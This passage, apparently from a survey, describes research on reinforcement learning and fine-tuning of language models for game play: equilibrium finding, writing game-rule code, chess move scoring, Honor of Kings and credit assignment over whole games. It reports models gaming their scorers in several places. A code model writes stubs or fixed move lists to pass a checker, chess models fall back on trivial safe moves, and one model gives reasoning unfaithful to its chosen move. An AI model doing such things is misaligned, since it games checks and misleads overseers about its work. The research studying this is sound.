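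The untrained model's failures are weak evidence about the strongest current models. In the card games that Shadarevian and colleagues solved exactly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose a move at least as good as any other against an equilibrium opponent in 99.1 percent of its decisions. Choosing a good move is easier than writing down an equilibrium, but a model at that level clearly does more than recite textbook games.

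### Does the trained model calculate?

Nie and colleagues tested whether the trained models had learned something general about payoff tables, starting with changes that shouldn't affect how well a model plays. Reordering the rows and columns should only reorder the probabilities, and adding the same amount to every payoff should leave them unchanged. Reordering changed the score by 0.02 to 0.05 on average, and shifting or rescaling the payoffs changed it by 0.03 to 0.04. These changes are small, but the test is easy to pass, because a model that always gave equal probabilities would get exactly the same score each time.

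In a harder test, Nie and colleagues hid a 3 × 3 game inside a larger one by adding *dominated* actions, which are worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. Every payoff in the new rows was lower than any in the original game. Row's payoffs in the new columns were higher than in any original column, as long as Row kept to the original rows. Neither player should use the new actions, so the solution doesn't change. As a control, they put the same 3 × 3 block in the corner of a larger payoff matrix whose other entries were random, so the new actions do affect the solution. The table gives the percentage of games solved with four attempts, from one training run of each kind.

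| Game | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 with dominated actions, 12 × 12 in total | 100 | 90 |
| 3 × 3 with dominated actions, 20 × 20 in total | 98 | 76 |
| 3 × 3 block with random payoffs around it, 12 × 12 in total | 6 | 2 |
| Ordinary random 12 × 12 game | 2 | 4 |

The untrained model solved none of the 12 × 12 games, so the ability to ignore bad actions came from training. The ability also extended to games larger than those in training, which had at most three actions per player. But the test doesn't show how the models found the dominated actions. The added payoffs all lay outside the range of the original game, so a model could succeed by ignoring rows and columns with extreme numbers. The control doesn't test dominated actions with ordinary-looking payoffs, which would force a model to compare actions.

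### Why larger games fail

Both methods almost completely fail on ordinary 12 × 12 games, and prompt length is not the main reason. When Nie and colleagues padded 3 × 3 prompts with irrelevant text to the length of 12 × 12 prompts, success stayed at 83 percent.

Some failures come from the output format, because a program has to read the model's two lists of probabilities. SFT on games with three to five actions instead of two or three raised success on 7 × 7 games from 32 to 62 percent, but the share of readable answers on 12 × 12 games fell from 99 percent to zero. Adapters four times as large didn't fix this.

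Training the model to write out its working made 93 percent of its 12 × 12 answers readable again, but it still solved only 4 percent of the games. The model therefore can't work out good strategies at this size, a problem that its poor formatting had hidden.

GRPO training can also collapse even when the scores are exact. Nie and colleagues normally combined four small batches before each update. When they updated after every small batch, using only two samples each time, the gradient grew to as much as 93 times its usual size and training collapsed within 500 steps.

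### Changed payoffs and the cost of using scores

There is a theoretical reason to expect training on scores to make a model more robust than training on solutions. If no payoff changes by more than $\delta$, the exploitability of a fixed pair of strategies changes by at most $2\delta$. Both $(Aq)_i$ and $(p^\top A)_j$ are averages of payoffs, so each changes by at most $\delta$, and exploitability is the difference between one value of each kind.

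A small change in a game's payoffs can change a solver's answer abruptly. Suppose two players each choose one of two sides, and Row wins $\varepsilon$ if they match and loses $\varepsilon$ if they don't. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the only equilibrium is for both players to mix equally. At $\varepsilon = 0$, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and a typical solver returns a single action for each player. A model that imitates the solver has to learn such jumps, even though a given strategy's exploitability score hardly changes.

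The experiments didn't confirm the expected advantage. Nie and colleagues tested the models on payoffs drawn from a bell curve, which fall near the middle of the range more often than the training payoffs did. In a first test with one run per method, GRPO solved 83 percent of 8 × 8 games and SFT solved 50 percent. When they repeated the test with 100 games and three runs per method, GRPO averaged 36 percent and SFT averaged 49 percent. The standard deviation between GRPO runs was 29 percentage points, so GRPO's first result was probably a lucky run.

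Equal mixing gets harder to beat on this kind of game as the tables grow, because random differences between actions average out. Equal mixing solved 47 percent of the 10 × 10 games, slightly more than SFT did, and all of the 20 × 20 games. The GRPO model that had done well at 8 × 8 solved none of the 20 × 20 games because none of its answers were readable.

In this experiment, learning from scores with GRPO produced a worse player than SFT did and took longer, at about 14 hours on one GPU compared with 4 hours. A standard solver quickly solves games this small, so there is no practical reason to avoid training on its solutions. The case for GRPO is stronger in games where a program can score a strategy but can't find a good one, and experiments on payoff tables don't test that situation.

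A model may not play the strategy it writes, even if that strategy gets a perfect score. Foster read a sample of replies from models playing a matching game. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4, the model calculated the equilibrium mix and then argued for one particular action. A random-number tool helped only when the model chose to use it. Gemma 4 used it in 98 percent of decisions when the two sides offered equal prizes, but in only 7 percent when one prize was larger.

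### Writing the rules of a game as code

Programs are another kind of answer that a computer can check, by running them. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, to turn a description of a game into Python code. The code has to list the legal moves, update the position after each move, and report whose turn it is and what each player has won. For games with hidden information, it also has to report what each player can see and generate game histories that fit what one player has seen.

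They used 23 games for training and kept seven for testing. They trained the model first with SFT on correct programs, then with GRPO, using eight programs per group. A checker scored each program in four stages. The table also shows the average result at each stage on the test games, in percent, and includes GPT-4o, an older and much larger model, for comparison.

| Stage | Weight | What the checker tests | Untrained | SFT and GRPO | GPT-4o |
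|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.15 | The code loads and has the required functions | 77.5 | 86.3 | 98.4 |
| Consistency | 0.25 | Random games run without crashes or contradictions | 70.2 | 75.1 | 84.6 |
| Rules | 0.30 | Sample games end as they should | 8.5 | 14.4 | 33.8 |
| Hidden information | 0.30 | Generated histories fit what a player saw | 3.3 | 5.3 | 14.0 |

The training score is the weighted sum of the four results, but a program has to pass each stage before the next one counts. Code that doesn't load scores 0. A program with a perfect structure that passes only one of the four consistency tests gets 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.21, and its later stages don't count. Another with a perfect structure that passes three of those tests and a fifth of the sample games gets 0.15 + 0.19 + 0.06 = 0.40. Both would get 0 with a pass-or-fail score.

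The average score across all stages rose from 47.3 percent to 53.2 percent with SFT and GRPO together. SFT alone reached 49.0 percent and GRPO alone reached 50.4 percent. *Grammar and Gameplay-aligned RL for Game Description Generation with LLMs* (2025) had already used SFT before GRPO for a similar task, to teach the model the output format first.

The trained model earns most of its score by writing code that runs, but it still gets the rules wrong most of the time. Nearly all of its improvement on rules came from two games. Its result rose from 2 to 21 percent on a chess variant and from 17 to 34 percent on Y, a game about connecting the sides of a board. This may be because the training set contained chess and Havannah, another connection game. But the training set also contained tic-tac-toe, and the result on a larger version of that game rose by only three percentage points.

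The checker has weaknesses that the model could learn to exploit. A stronger language model wrote the sample games, about five per game, and some may be wrong. The small model also tended to leave the hardest function, which generates possible histories, as a stub that returned an empty list. Serapio and colleagues added a check for such stubs, but the trained model still often wrote a fixed list of moves with a comment that this was a simplification. One of its published programs crashes at the first request for legal moves, and every move in any direction shifts the first player's piece.

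A separate program turns the code for the rules into a strategy using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plays out many possible continuations of the current position and favours moves that led to good results. In a game with hidden cards, the program first generates several histories that fit what the player has seen, then searches from each of them.

Search makes a strategy more robust than a memorised plan because it responds to whatever position comes up. But it follows the rules as coded, and a single wrong rule can make a losing move look like a winning one. Serapio and colleagues didn't test how well their programs play, so the higher scores are evidence of better code but not yet of better strategies.

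### Writing the playing program itself

A more direct approach would be to train a model with GRPO to write the program that chooses the moves. No published study appears to have done this and measured how well the programs play, although tutorials show how to set it up.

Unsloth's *Tutorial* trains OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to write a Python function that plays 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together to make larger numbers. The separate rewards add up to 22 points for a program that reaches the 2048 tile, 4 for one that runs but doesn't reach it, and −5 for an answer with no usable function. A program that imports forbidden software also loses 20 points. Every program in a group plays with the same random seed.

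The tutorial uses groups of only two answers, so when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the gap between their rewards no longer matters. A winning program paired with a losing one gets the same advantage as a losing program paired with an answer that contains no code. The tutorial reports no results.

Hugging Face's *RL Training with OpenEnv* uses a graded score for the same game. A program whose highest tile is 64 gets 0.55, one that reaches 512 gets 0.82, and one that reaches 2048 gets 1. However, the tutorial's training loop only collects games and scores, without updating the model.

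Other researchers have a model write game-playing programs but improve the programs without training the model. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a model keeps revising its program until the program wins more than 60 percent of games against a pool of earlier programs. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has a model write programs that respond to a mixture of earlier strategies, in place of the usual neural network. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, but to train a small model that plays the game directly, while a separate model writes programs.

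*AutoHarness* (2026) scores such programs 0 if they make an illegal move, and otherwise 0.5 plus half the game's final result. The finished programs did better than GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort in 3 of 16 single-player games, worse in 5 and equally well in 8. They cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. *AutoHarness* doesn't try this with two-player games, because a good program for those often has to search through the opponent's possible replies during play.

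## Training move by move in chess and Honor of Kings

Chess is far too large for a program to compute a strategy's exploitability. But chess engines evaluate single moves better than any human player, which makes a simpler kind of training possible. Each prompt contains one position, the model's answer ends in one move, and a program scores that move without playing the rest of the game. Researchers have trained language models this way on chess and on Honor of Kings, a team battle game made by Tencent.

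### How single-move training works

Suppose the model answers the same position eight times. Four answers choose a move that gives a 70 percent chance of winning, three choose a move that gives 55 percent, and one gives away the queen, which leaves a 10 percent chance. The mean is 0.57 and the standard deviation is 0.19, so the advantages are about +0.69, −0.10 and −2.46.

The scorer can be an engine such as Stockfish, which searches many moves ahead, or a *value network*, a neural network that estimates the chance of winning without searching. Moves can also be compared with a reference move, scoring 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

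This design removes most of the luck that makes whole games hard to learn from. It also identifies which move deserves credit, because an engine's evaluation already accounts for the likely next moves. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites this and a lack of computing power for anything longer as reasons for training on single moves. But the model never has to carry out a plan over several moves or play on from its own mistakes. And in quiet positions, where the best moves differ by a percentage point or less, dividing by the standard deviation can turn the scorer's small errors into full-sized updates.

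### Matching the solution or estimating the chance of winning

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, compared a sparse score with a graded one. They took puzzles from the chess site Lichess, in which one sequence of moves wins, and split them into 19,200 positions. The prompt described the position and listed the legal moves. The sparse score was 1 if the model chose the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. The graded score was the chance of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by a value network trained on 15 billion moves annotated by Stockfish. This network solves 95.4 percent of Lichess puzzles by itself, so its errors were a minor problem.

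With the sparse score, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B learned nothing, probably because so few of their groups contained a solution. Only Qwen2.5-7B made progress. The graded score generally worked better, and it also beat SFT on the solution moves without any reasoning. Even so, every model levelled off at 25 to 30 percent of puzzles. A chess program rated 1800 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, solves 66.5 percent. (On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher than the opponent can expect about 76 percent of the points.)

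Hwang and colleagues then tested whether the models lacked good examples of reasoning. They fine-tuned two of them on 1,000 chess analyses written by OpenAI's o3 and repeated the GRPO training with the graded score. The models compared candidate moves and justified their choices in much more detail, but Qwen2.5-7B reached the same plateau as before and Llama 3.1 8B did worse.

Their explanation is that the models knew too little chess to begin with. They gave six untrained models a position and one to five moves, and asked for the resulting position. All six scored 0 percent. In another test, models trained to follow instructions picked the better of two moves 52 to 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

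The 0 percent figure may exaggerate the problem. The notation for a position also records castling rights and move counters, so if only exact matches counted, an answer with every piece in the right place could still fail. Hwang and colleagues ran these tests only on models without chess training. The results are good evidence that the models started with a poor grasp of the board, but they don't show whether GRPO improved it.

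### Scoring a move by its rank

A graded score isn't always a good one. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SFT on chess discussions and on moves that stronger models had chosen and explained, then with GRPO. Their main score gave 0.6 for choosing one of Stockfish's top three moves, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.1 for the right format. They also tried a score based on the move's rank among all legal moves, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst, plus the same format bonus.

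The table shows the results on 1,000 positions where the prompt listed the legal moves. The last column compares the chance of winning after the chosen move with the average over all legal moves, and counts an illegal move as a certain loss.

| Player | Legal moves (%) | Top-three moves (%) | Advantage over the average move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 100 | 14.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 96.9 | 23.4 | +15.1 |
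| SFT, then GRPO on rank | 90.3 | 12.7 | −9.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO on top-three moves | 92.9 | 40.2 | +41.1 |

The rank-based score probably harmed the model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the run with that score used 10,000 positions and the main run used 56,000. But too little training would normally leave a model playing about as well as it did at the start, and this one became much worse, choosing top moves less often than a random player.

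Rank doesn't reflect how much better one move is than another. In a position with 31 legal moves, each place in the ranking is worth about 0.03. If the best move wins and the second-best loses, their scores still differ by only 0.03, the same as for two equally harmless pawn moves ranked next to each other. A model can therefore earn a decent score by reliably choosing ordinary moves, and Liu and colleagues suspect that theirs did.

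*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by changing only the score. It tested the chance of winning, the rank, and the expected result, which is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. The expected result led to the best learning on puzzles, which is not surprising because it measures what a player wants.

A very sparse score was no better in *ChessArena*. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only top-three moves, with nothing for legality or format, the model's outputs became much less varied and training collapsed. Their final mixture avoided this, but the trained model still relied heavily on the list of legal moves. Without the list, 88 percent of its moves were legal and only 20 percent were among the top three. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may draw more on memorised patterns than on strategic understanding.

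### Removing moves the model has already tried

Even with a good score, a group teaches little if all eight answers choose the same move. The method in *VAM*, verbalised action masking, forces variety by changing the prompt. Along with the legal moves, the prompt contains a list of allowed moves, and any answer outside that list gets a fixed penalty. For each position, training goes as follows:

1. Allow every legal move and sample eight answers.
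2. If one of them is the engine's best move, stop.
3. Otherwise, remove the moves the model has just tried from the allowed list and sample eight more.
4. Continue for up to four rounds, then update the model on all the groups.

Each round forms its own GRPO group, so the algorithm only compares answers to the same prompt. If a model keeps choosing the same three moves out of 30, ordinary sampling may never try the others. With masking, the second round allows only the other 27. The model still chooses among the remaining moves itself, so the samples come from its own policy and GRPO needs no correction.

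The data in *VAM* also help explain why sparse scores fail in chess. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B found the solution in 5.7 percent of attempts and Qwen2.5-7B in 8.9 percent. A random choice among 30 moves would succeed 3.3 percent of the time. With a match score, at least 62 percent of the smaller model's groups of eight attempts would contain no solution, as would at least 47 percent of the larger model's. This fits the result of Hwang and colleagues, in which the larger Qwen model learned from the sparse score and the smaller one didn't.

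Zhang and colleagues trained both models on 100,000 positions and tested them on 10,000 new puzzles. With the same number of rollouts, masking beat plain GRPO on both models, and the 3-billion-parameter model with masking beat the 7-billion-parameter model without it. Both methods also beat SFT on the models' own correct answers. Masking gave the models no chess information beyond the engine's scores, so poor exploration must have caused part of plain GRPO's shortfall.

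Hwang and colleagues had used standard chess notation, which marks a check with a plus sign and a checkmate with a hash sign. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote each move as a starting square and a destination, without these marks, because a model can use them to pick out strong moves without processing the board position.

The whole-game test measured *average centipawn loss*, which is how much a move worsens the engine's evaluation on average, in hundredths of a pawn. The models played Stockfish at its lowest skill setting, with 50 games at each of two search depths. Masking again gave better results than plain GRPO. But the masked models in this test had trained on positions from games against an engine, while the plain GRPO models appear to have trained on the fixed collection, so some of the improvement could come from the positions rather than from masking.

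The choice of positions probably matters. When Zhang and colleagues used masking with both sources, training on the fixed collection produced models that were better at puzzles, while training on the engine games produced models that were better at whole games. Puzzle positions always contain something to find, unlike most positions in a game, so a model that improves on one kind may not have learned a strategy that carries over to the other.

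### Learning single moves or whole lines

What a model learns before GRPO also affects how it uses reasoning afterwards. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on several kinds of chess data, then trained each version with Dr. GRPO, using DAPO's higher clipping limit and no KL penalty. Before this training, the model produced a legal move only 8 percent of the time when the prompt didn't list the options.

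Two kinds of data worked best. *Best-move* data pairs a position with only the engine's preferred move. *Best-line* data continues for four to six moves, counting both players', and ends with the resulting change in the engine's evaluation. The largest runs used mostly one kind or the other, with small amounts of everything else, and the final model was trained on best-move data, then best-line data. The table compares them after reinforcement learning with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025.

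| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Best move | Best line | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves, with no list in the prompt (%) | 94 | 98 | 93 | 98 |
| Average rank of those legal moves (1 is best) | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Finding the best of five moves (%) | 57 | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Finding the worst of five moves (%) | 79 | 58 | 62 | 64 |
| Checkmates with unusual sets of pieces (%) | 78.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 14.8 |
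| Quality of reasoning, by a model's rating (1 to 10) | 7.0 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

After a small amount of training, the final 7-billion-parameter model chose better moves than a model many times its size. But its lead disappeared on the tasks that depart most from ordinary games. In the clearest test of robustness in any of the chess studies, which used unusual sets of pieces, it found a checkmate about one time in seven, while gpt-oss-120b found one nearly four times in five.

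The model also played poorly in full games against o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect this is because they trained it mostly on middlegame and endgame positions, which left it weak in the opening. That is plausible, though training on single moves also gives a model no practice at following up its own moves.

Some of the weaker versions learned to play safe, trivial moves instead of finding good ones. One had been trained only to predict moves, using examples written by the model Llama 4 Maverick. During reinforcement learning, its share of legal moves rose from 34 to 82 percent, but the average rank of those moves fell from 0.63 to 0.52. By the end, 55 percent of its answers were trivial, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling a rook. Such moves are usually legal, so they reliably earn a middling score. Training on several chess tasks at once made trivial moves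 less common, but even the final model played them 22 percent of the time.

Imitating the language of analysis helped no more here than it had with o3's analyses. Dionisopoulos and colleagues wrote a program that described a real engine search in sentences, including candidate moves, replies, evaluations and reasons for abandoning a line. Every statement was accurate, but after reinforcement learning, the model trained on these texts averaged a rank of 0.53, compared with 0.71 for one trained on the same number of tokens of best-move data. Most of the text consisted of stock phrases. In a separate test, a small model learned to predict 71 percent of the text's tokens almost perfectly, but only 29 percent of the tokens in best-move data, where nearly every token depends on the position.

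### When the reasoning doesn't match the move

The best-move version played well but wrote poor explanations. In one answer, it discussed moving its king to f2, then suggested activating its rooks, and finally played b2–b3, a move it had never mentioned. Its answers hadn't become longer during training, and it wasn't just playing trivial moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it had learned to choose a move directly from the position, and that its explanations were only attempts to justify that choice afterward.

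The GRPO training signal does not correct this, because the score depends only on the move and the reasoning receives the same advantage as the move. Best-line data may help because each example is a sequence of moves and replies followed by an evaluation, which already resembles useful analysis. The model trained on this data kept its reasoning consistent with its moves and was more stable during reinforcement learning, though its moves were somewhat weaker.

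Dionisopoulos and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as a judge to measure *faithfulness*, the agreement between reasoning and move. For each model, it rated 400 answers from 1 to 10 for faithfulness, and separately for how effective and how efficient the reasoning was. They instructed the judge to ignore whether statements about the board were true. The last row of the table is the average of the three ratings.

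Two of the researchers also rated samples of the answers without knowing which model had written them. On faithfulness, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with one researcher's and 0.43 with the other's, which means they account for 46 and 18 percent of the variation in those ratings. Agreement at this level is enough to detect a large difference between models, like the one between best-move and best-line training, but not to trust the rating of a single answer. On effectiveness, the correlations were lower, at 0.41 and 0.24.

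Text can also get a high rating merely by sounding good. The untrained Qwen model averaged 6.3, higher than any of the trained versions, although only 12 percent of the moves it mentioned were legal. Dionisopoulos and colleagues therefore measured accuracy separately, with a program that checked the moves named in the reasoning. In the final model, the share of these moves that were legal rose from 47 to 90 percent during reinforcement learning, even though the score did not reward accurate reasoning.

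A high faithfulness rating doesn't show that the reasoning produced the move, because a model could choose a move first and then write a convincing case for it. The judge also reads one answer at a time, so it could miss template collapse, where the reasoning hardly changes from one position to the next.

### Honor of Kings: strategy or imitation?

Honor of Kings, in which two teams fight over towers, monsters and territory, has no equivalent of Stockfish. *Think in Games* (Liao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used human players' decisions to score the model. It took game states from recorded matches and had the model choose from about 40 team-level actions, such as pushing the top lane or defending the base. The model scored 1 if its choice matched the player's and 0 otherwise.

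A player's intention isn't always visible at a given moment, so a program filled in the missing labels. For example, if a player attacked a dragon, the program also gave the moments just before the attack the dragon label. When two labels overlapped, it kept the one that experts had ranked as more important.

| Model | Training | Agreement with the reference action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | None on this game | 86.67 |
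| Qwen2.5-14B | None on this game | 53.25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SFT | 70.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GRPO | 79.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SFT, then GRPO | 83.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None on this game | 66.67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO | 86.84 |
| Qwen3-14B | None on this game | 82.89 |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT, then GRPO | 90.91 |

GRPO clearly raised agreement, by 20 points or more for the two Qwen2.5 models. The best model's lead over DeepSeek-R1 is less certain. Most of these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 76 or 77 (90.91 percent is 70 out of 77), which suggests a very small test set. If so, the lead is about three positions and could easily be due to chance.

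The score measures how well the model imitates human players. The recorded matches included equal numbers of wins and losses, so the model earned as much for copying a losing player's mistake as for copying a winning player's good decision. It earned nothing for finding a better action than the human's. All the players were above a certain skill level, so their choices are a reasonable guide, but matching them can't show that the model plays better than they do. Liao and colleagues didn't test whether a team following the model's advice would win more games.

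A match score also discourages variety. Suppose 60 percent of skilled players would attack in some position and 40 percent would defend. A model that always answers "attack" matches 60 percent of the time, while one that copies the human proportions matches only 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²). GRPO therefore pushes the model towards the most common choice, whereas SFT on the same actions would teach it the proportions. Always making the most common choice could be a weakness in a game where opponents try to anticipate each other.

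The model adapts its advice to the state of the game, but it understands that state less well than its choice of actions suggests. Experienced players graded answers to open questions about game situations. On the questions that depended most on the current state, the trained Qwen2.5-32B was fully correct 40 percent of the time, up from 30 percent before training. DeepSeek-R1 scored 57 percent, though the two models predicted actions about equally well. In one published example, a trained model wrote that its team was outnumbered when both sides had three heroes left, but still gave sensible advice to attack a weakened tower with a teammate.

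### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches models anything new. Some think it only makes a model more likely to give good answers that it could already produce some of the time after pretraining, while others think it can build abilities that the model didn't have.

Hwang and colleagues take the first view, and the plateau they found is the strongest evidence for it from chess. Models with little knowledge of the board stopped improving at about the same level, whether or not they had been trained on o3's analyses. Hwang and colleagues contrast this with maths, which pretraining covers far more thoroughly. Other studies also suggest that the starting point matters. Liu and colleagues' model couldn't produce valid moves during reinforcement learning without first going through SFT on chess discussions. Dionisopoulos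 and colleagues found that a model's scores after SFT predicted how well it would do after reinforcement learning.

But a plateau in one training run doesn't prove that the method has a fixed limit. The language models trained on only 19,200 positions, while the value network that scored their moves had learned from 15 billion annotated examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength through self-play and search, without human games, so reinforcement learning can create chess knowledge given enough training. The action masking results are also evidence against a fixed limit, because the same small models improved when they tried a wider range of moves.

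The best evidence that GRPO-style training adds something comes from the final model of Dionisopoulos and colleagues. During reinforcement learning, the average rank of its moves rose from 0.58 to 0.83, and the share of cases in which it found the best of five moves rose from 31 to 62 percent. It also improved from 59 to 82 percent on factual questions about the board, such as whether one piece could capture another, although reinforcement learning did not include these questions. SFT had included such questions, though, so reinforcement learning may have made existing knowledge easier to use.

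In maths, researchers often approach this dispute by giving the original model many attempts. If it eventually finds the answers that the trained model gives at once, training may only have made them more likely. This test means little for single chess moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, 64 random guesses will include the best one 89 percent of the time, so even a model that picks moves at random would appear to have the ability already. A fairer test would use answers too long to guess, such as the position after five moves, and compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. Hwang and colleagues ran this kind of test, but only on models before reinforcement learning.

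On present evidence, missing chess knowledge makes GRPO much slower and can stop it from getting started, but nobody has shown that it limits how well the model can eventually play. SFT on moves is an effective way to supply that knowledge. Hwang and colleagues mention a language model that reached an Elo rating of 1788 without search after being fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens of complete games.

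Strong play and good explanations can also come from different parts of a system. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a 4-billion-parameter model that plays at an Elo rating of 2697 and explains its moves in words. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen contains a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which reads the board and is rated 2987 by itself. Without that network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 games. The lower rating may underestimate what a language model of this size could learn from text, because Queen also lost its means of reading the board.

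These results don't set a limit for the frontier models of late 2026, because the trained models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters and the strongest comparison models date from 2025. Scores already differed widely among those comparison models. In *ChessArena*, where solving a puzzle required getting every move right, o3 solved 55.6 percent of puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14 percent, while the trained Qwen3-8B solved 10.5 percent. No language model in that study won a game against Maia-1100, a program designed to play like a human amateur, but this may not be true of models released more than a year later.

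## Training on wins and losses of whole games

A chess engine can score every move, but most games have no engine that good. In those games, the model can play to the end and receive a score for the result. This also trains abilities that single-move training leaves out, such as carrying out a plan over several moves and recovering from a mistake. But the result is harder to learn from because it gives only one score for all the model's decisions in the game.

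Suppose 40 moves contribute independently and equally to the final margin. Each move then accounts for a fortieth of the variance in that margin. Estimating the value of one move from final margins therefore takes about 40 times as many games as estimating it from a score for that move alone. Luck in the cards or the opponent's play further increases the number of games needed.

In games with discussion, such as Avalon, training also uses the same win-or-loss score for deduction, persuasion and voting. If a player works out who is lying but explains it badly and loses, the update makes both the correct deduction and the bad explanation less likely.

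### Giving every move the final score

The simplest solution is to give every move in a game the same credit. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) do this in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* and call their version multi-step GRPO. The model plays a group of games from the same starting position, and the algorithm adds up each game's rewards, including penalties for badly formatted answers. It then calculates one advantage per game in the usual way and gives it to every token of every move. The prompt for each move contains only the current state of the game.

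In Snake, the player steers a growing snake, gaining 1 point for each apple and losing 3 for a crash, which ends the game. Suppose four games end with totals of −3, −3, −2 and 1. Their GRPO advantages are about −0.76, −0.76, −0.15 and +1.68. If the snake in the last game ate four apples and then crashed, the move that caused the crash also gets an advantage of +1.68.

Dilkes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on Snake and Frozen Lake. In Frozen Lake, the player must cross a small grid without falling into a hole and gets 1 point for reaching the goal. In the slippery version, the player often slides in an unintended direction. The table shows average scores before and after training, over eight runs each.

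| Test game | Trained on Snake | Trained on Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Snake | −2.61 → −1.49 | −2.70 → −2.67 |
| Snake with poisoned apples | −3.30 → −3.51 | −3.30 → −3.31 |
| Frozen Lake | −0.21 → 0.05 | −0.16 → 0.57 |
| Frozen Lake, slippery | 0.02 → 0.13 | 0.04 → 0.23 |

On ordinary Frozen Lake, the trained model beat an untrained model with 72 billion parameters, which scored 0.38. Some of the gain came from learning to give valid answers. Frozen Lake itself has no negative rewards, so the negative averages before training must come from the half-point penalty for invalid actions.

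The Snake results varied much more. The standard deviation between runs was 1.09, about as large as the average gain. The best run reached 0.45, while a deep Q-network, a conventional game-playing neural network trained only on Snake, scored 4.58. Dilkes and colleagues suspect that the model explored too little and that the shared score weakened the signal from good moves.

The poisoned apples test whether an agent adapts to changed payoffs. The prompt explains that each apple now subtracts a point, so a player who reads the rules should avoid them. The average score barely changed compared with the spread between runs, but the agent that had become best at ordinary Snake did considerably worse than the untrained model because it had learned to go for apples whatever the prompt said about them.

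Dilkes and colleagues also tried training on 25 of every 100 games, favouring those with the most extreme scores. This took less than a third of the time and ended at −0.72, versus −0.86 for training on all 100. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs. In a game with more luck, the most extreme results would often be due to luck.

### Comparing moves made from the same state

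A better way to divide the credit is to compare what different games did in the same situation. Sampling several moves at every state and playing each one out would be very expensive. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, found that games in a group often pass through the same states anyway, because they start from the same place and the model wanders in circles. Their method, GiGPO, works as follows:

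1. Play a group of complete games from the same start and calculate each game's ordinary GRPO advantage, $A^E$.
2. Find every state that occurs more than once, within a game or across games, and collect the moves made from it.
3. Give each of these moves a *discounted return*, the sum of later rewards, with each reward multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay.
4. Compare the returns within each state's group, which gives a second advantage, $A^S$.
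5. Train on $A^E + \omega A^S$, where $\omega$ sets the weight of the second part. Feng and colleagues used $\omega = 1$.

One example in the GiGPO paper comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one attempt, the model opens the wrong item from a page of search results, goes back and chooses the right one. In another, it moves from the same page to the next and never finds the right item. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and choosing the right item immediately earns 1 point, the three choices made from that page have returns of 0.81, 1 and 0. Subtracting their mean gives advantages of +0.21, +0.40 and −0.60. Ordinary GRPO would give the first two choices the same advantage. GiGPO ranks them correctly but still gives the wrong choice a positive advantage, because the attempt eventually succeeded.

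The table shows success rates in percent on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks of up to 50 steps. The trained models are Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained with groups of eight, and their results are averages of three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
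| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, no division by standard deviation | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

GiGPO beat GRPO in every reported comparison, and removing either of its two advantages considerably lowered the success rate. GiGPO added about half a second to a six-minute training step. PPO, which uses a critic to estimate the value of intermediate states, did slightly better than GRPO with the larger model and worse with the smaller one, so these results don't show whether a critic is worth the extra computing resources.

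GiGPO depends on states repeating exactly, and if none do, it is the same as GRPO. In ALFWorld, more than 65 percent of states occurred at least twice, but chess games soon diverge, and two discussions among players almost never match word for word. *STAPO* (2026), a later method built on the same idea, groups free-text states by similarity instead, which risks comparing moves from situations that look alike but call for different play. Hidden cards cause a related problem, since two players who see the same thing may face opponents holding different cards.

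ALFWorld and WebShop have no opponents, so these results show better learning over many steps but not better strategy against an opponent.

### Win-or-loss scores in hidden-role games

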